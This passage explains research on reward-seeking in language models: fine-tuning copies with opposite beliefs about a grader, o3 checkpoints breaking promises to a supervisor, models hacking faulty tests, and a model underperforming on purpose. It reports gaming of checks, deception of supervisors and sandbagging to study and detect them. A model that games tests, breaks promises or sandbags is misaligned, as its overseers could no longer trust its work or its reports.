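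The researchers could also have told the model in its prompt what the grader wanted, but capable models recognize this as a test. One model in their experiments reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it was seeking reward while appearing loyal to users. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict between the grader and users as a test and wrote the code that users supposedly preferred.

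### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organization Apollo Research and at OpenAI, instead changed what the model had learned. They used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on invented articles, memos and textbooks that all treat a false claim as true. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on that information, because the model might otherwise have copied the behaviour.

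The first experiments used three choices of Python style that have no right answer: whether to build a list with an explicit loop or a comprehension (a compact one-line form), whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors gracefully or stop at once.

Suppose the documents convince a model that the grader likes comprehensions, and it starts writing them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. This did happen in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and began to use them. The researchers therefore made each set of documents describe a conflict:

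1. They fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers style f and another party prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and record how often each uses style f.
4. They subtract:

gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the other party prefers f

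In each conflict, the grader was opposed to the community of users, OpenAI's leadership, or an invented European law that served as a control. Each side of a conflict had about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens. In the notation used for the clinic, the gap compares P(f | do(one set of beliefs)) with P(f | do(the opposite set)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

For most comparisons the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting. A rise from 50% to 59% and a rise from 90% to 99% are both nine percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by 1.4 and the second by 11. Without the conversion, a large effect could look small when a model already uses a style almost all the time.

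### Checking the measure on models with known aims

The researchers first tested the measure on models whose aims they already knew. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users was 81 percentage points.

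The result for the user-pleasing model was less clear. In three of the four sets of tasks, it leaned slightly toward the grader when the grader and users conflicted. The researchers attribute this more to the model than to the measure, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and pleasing users was the least well learned of the three aims. Training did move the model toward users compared with the original. Their explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the sign of a single gap is less trustworthy than a change between two versions of the same model.

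A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by changing the tests. In both, the gap in favour of the grader grew, here averaged over conflicts with users, leadership and the law:

| Model | Before training to hack rewards | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

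These figures are for comprehensions on the short Python tasks. The synthetic documents did not mention test files, so a narrow habit of editing test files would not explain why these models became more likely to use whichever style the grader supposedly liked. Apart from the measurements, Redwood had the impression that the training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b than on Kimi.

### What changed as o3 trained

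The researchers then measured four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks and scored only the style of the code. Ten of the sets included a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report.

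Averaged over all 14, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The estimated probability of growth was almost 1 in all three cases. For the pairs without the grader, it was 0.62, 0.84 and 0.98, and the changes were smaller. This suggests that later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to any authority in the documents, because those pairs should then have shown similar growth.

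The trend was uneven across tasks. It was strong on short Python problems and on the promise-keeping task, but on the ethical dilemmas the probability that the grader had gained on users was only 0.17. On ordinary programming exercises, the three probabilities ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. The researchers don't know why the trend differed between tasks. They describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, not a fixed trait. A model might try to satisfy the user in conversation but think about graders when a task resembles its training.

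### The broken promise

Quotation marks are harmless, so the next experiment tested honesty instead of style. In the promise-keeping task, a model needs a certain tool to finish its work, but to get the necessary access rights, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then break the promise and finish, or keep it and admit failure.

One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewarded finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other learned the reverse.

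| | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Model that follows the grader | Breaks the promise | Keeps it |
| Model that follows the leadership | Keeps the promise | Breaks it |
| Early o3 checkpoint: promises broken | 40% | 24% |
| Late o3 checkpoint: promises broken | 87% | 9% |

The gap rose from 16 points for the early checkpoint to 78 for the late one. It was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one in a second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. In one of the late checkpoint's transcripts, the model recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as unacceptable, considered what the grader would mark as a pass, made the promise and used the tool anyway.

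The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished barely changed what the model did. The opposite belief nearly stopped it from breaking promises. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below the original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that this happened because all the documents discuss honesty and promises, which made these more prominent regardless of what the documents said the grader wanted.

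Subtracting one copy's rate from the other's removes this side effect if it is equally strong in both, just as rewriting a film review twice cancelled the editor's incidental corrections. Because of the side effect, neither rate alone shows how often o3 would break a promise in ordinary use. The rates are even less informative about the released o3, because these checkpoints had no safety training, so the experiment cannot show whether such training removes reward-seeking or teaches a model that graders reward honesty.

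### Other explanations for the trend

When asked directly, all the checkpoints could recall the facts about equally well, so the late checkpoint probably wasn't just better at remembering the documents. It did mention the invented preferences more often, in about 11% of the longest fifth of its chains of thought on the ten added tasks, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint.

Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the answers in which a model correctly recalled a preference, and the gap still grew. This helps, but the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten added tasks, and none on several. Those few answers may also be unusual. If the early checkpoint mentioned the grader only when it was already inclined to please it, the filtered answers from different checkpoints would not be comparable.

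The trend persisted among answers of similar length, so longer reasoning did not account for it. It also persisted when measured in plain percentages instead of log-odds. The trend could still arise because better programmers associate graders with code more closely than they associate users or executives with it. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they did not run that test. All the evidence about how reward-seeking changes during ordinary training comes from this one run.

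The method also assumes that fine-tuning changes the intended belief and little else. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a follow-up post from the Apollo team, describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would remove its abilities if it scored too highly on a benchmark. The model sometimes concluded that they had already removed them, and did badly on purpose because it thought it wasn't smart enough to do well. Document fine-tuning might also undo some of a finished model's safety training, which would make the model look worse than it is. This wasn't a problem for the o3 checkpoints, which had no safety training to undo, but it could be for released models.

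Models may eventually recognize invented documents as readily as they now recognize a suspicious prompt. A scan of the study's transcripts found no clear case of a model doing so. In the discussion under the researchers' forum post, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of them expects that simply training on fake documents may fail with more capable models, whose knowledge of the world is more consistent. A zero gap in such a model would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the model does not act on beliefs about its grader or that it did not believe the documents.

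### Knowledge that comes before cheating

The o3 experiments implanted beliefs about the grader, whereas Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied what models learn about a real grader during training. They used GRPO to train open models on programming problems, with rewards based on an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. A complete set of tests, not used in training, showed whether a program worked. An attempt counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

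The score on the faulty tests rose to 86%. The score on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%, while hacking increased to about 65% of attempts.

Beigi and colleagues use the name PRIME, from the initials of their title, for three abilities: judging whether a program solves the problem, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and explaining how a program that doesn't solve it could pass. At each checkpoint they showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked about each ability. Two other language models scored the answers. The researchers also looked for directions in the network's internal activity that went with high scores. The abilities appeared in order, before hacking became common:

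| What appeared | Training step, from internal activity | Training step, from the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a program is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining how the tests can be fooled | 96 | 103 |
| Sustained hacking, at least 25% of attempts | – | 164 |

The exact lead times depend on where the researchers set the thresholds, and the first ability is just part of being a good programmer. The forecasts are more convincing because they compare checkpoints with similar behaviour. Among checkpoints that hacked in less than 5% of attempts, those with a low PRIME score hacked in 5% of attempts 20 steps later, while those with a high score hacked in 37%. That 37% is higher than the later rate of 25% for checkpoints that had a low score but were already hacking in 15–30% of attempts.

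A measure like this could be useful because visible cheating may not increase steadily. In some programming environments, models try to rewrite the program that scores them, fail, go back to solving problems honestly, and then try a different way of cheating when honest work earns too little reward. Someone tracking only the rate of successful hacks might mistake the lull for an improvement.

The models' descriptions of their cheating also changed. When they reasoned about a program that passed the faulty tests without solving the problem, they described it as correct in 82% of cases at step 40 and 14% at step 200. Over the same period, the share of cases in which they described it as wrong rose from 11% to 74%. An early hack could therefore be a mistake that happened to earn reward, while a late one usually came from a model that could distinguish passing the tests from solving the problem.

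### Changing the grader in mid-training

At step 180, when the model was hacking about 40% of the time, the researchers made several copies and continued training each with a different reward. They did not tell the models about the change.

When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes, hacking moved to the remaining one. After 60 more steps, hacking made up 49–61% of attempts, depending on which loophole was left. The model became better at explaining that loophole 12 to 17 steps before it started exploiting it more.

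When the complete tests supplied the reward, hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the PRIME score hardly moved. When the researchers restored the faulty tests, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Correcting the reward had changed the model's behavior but had not erased what it had learned. Random rewards, which served as a control in the experiments on mathematics, had a different effect here, lowering the PRIME score from 0.74 to about 0.15, close to that of an honest model.

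Finally, Beigi and colleagues suppressed the three internal directions while the model worked. Hacking fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they suppressed random directions or ones associated with good programming. Accuracy on programming tasks without a grader fell only from 61% to 59%. So the directions affect hacking and don't just reflect it. But suppressing them also reduced honest solutions that passed the faulty tests but only some of the complete tests, and ordinary failures became more common. Beigi and colleagues do not consider suppression a clean remedy.

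These directions come from recordings of the network's activity as it read questions about whether the tests would accept a program and why. This is a weakness, because a model might be able to answer such questions without considering them when it writes code. The suppression experiment changed the model's behaviour, which partly answers this objection, but it doesn't show that the model was reasoning about the tests in the way its answers suggest.

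### How much does the model know about its reward?

The PRIME models could accurately predict what a real grader would accept and explain why. But they moved to a new loophole only after further training, so the move may show fast learning more than existing understanding. The o3 checkpoints changed their behaviour without receiving any reward under the new rules. If they had only learned habits that used to earn reward, new information about the grader should not have mattered so much. Their beliefs about the grader were false, though, so while the experiment shows that they acted on those beliefs, it doesn't show that they had correctly worked out what caused their rewards.

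Related findings suggest that both things can happen in the same model. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 describes internal representations of a grader that became stronger over training, and suppressing them lowered the model's reward. However, passages quoted by a reader under the Apollo team's forum post describe the effects of suppression as mainly superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic and presentational habits that graders encourage. Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misbehaviour. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) reports a cruder form of the same tendency. Reinforcement learning could make a model pursue a payoff displayed on its screen, even in unfamiliar domains and at the expense of its real task.

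Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. The late o3 checkpoint came close to this when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, because it usually gave up on finishing the task. Turner's prediction that models would not come to aim at reward therefore looks too strong for language models that already know what graders are. But Turner's main claim was that reward would not become what an agent primarily values for its own sake, and a choice between two programming outcomes doesn't show what a model values. The experiments also didn't require any checkpoint to choose between pleasing its grader and taking control of the reward, which would be reward tampering.

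A model might try to please its grader because that is its only goal, or because it wants to avoid retraining that would change some other goal. The second motive would be more dangerous, since the model would have no reason to behave well once graders lost their power over it. Højmark and colleagues' measure gives the same result for both motives. The Apollo team thinks current reward-seeking mostly comes from the first, and proposes testing this by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether the grader can affect its long-term goals, then checking whether the copy that believes the grader can't affect them still tries to please it.
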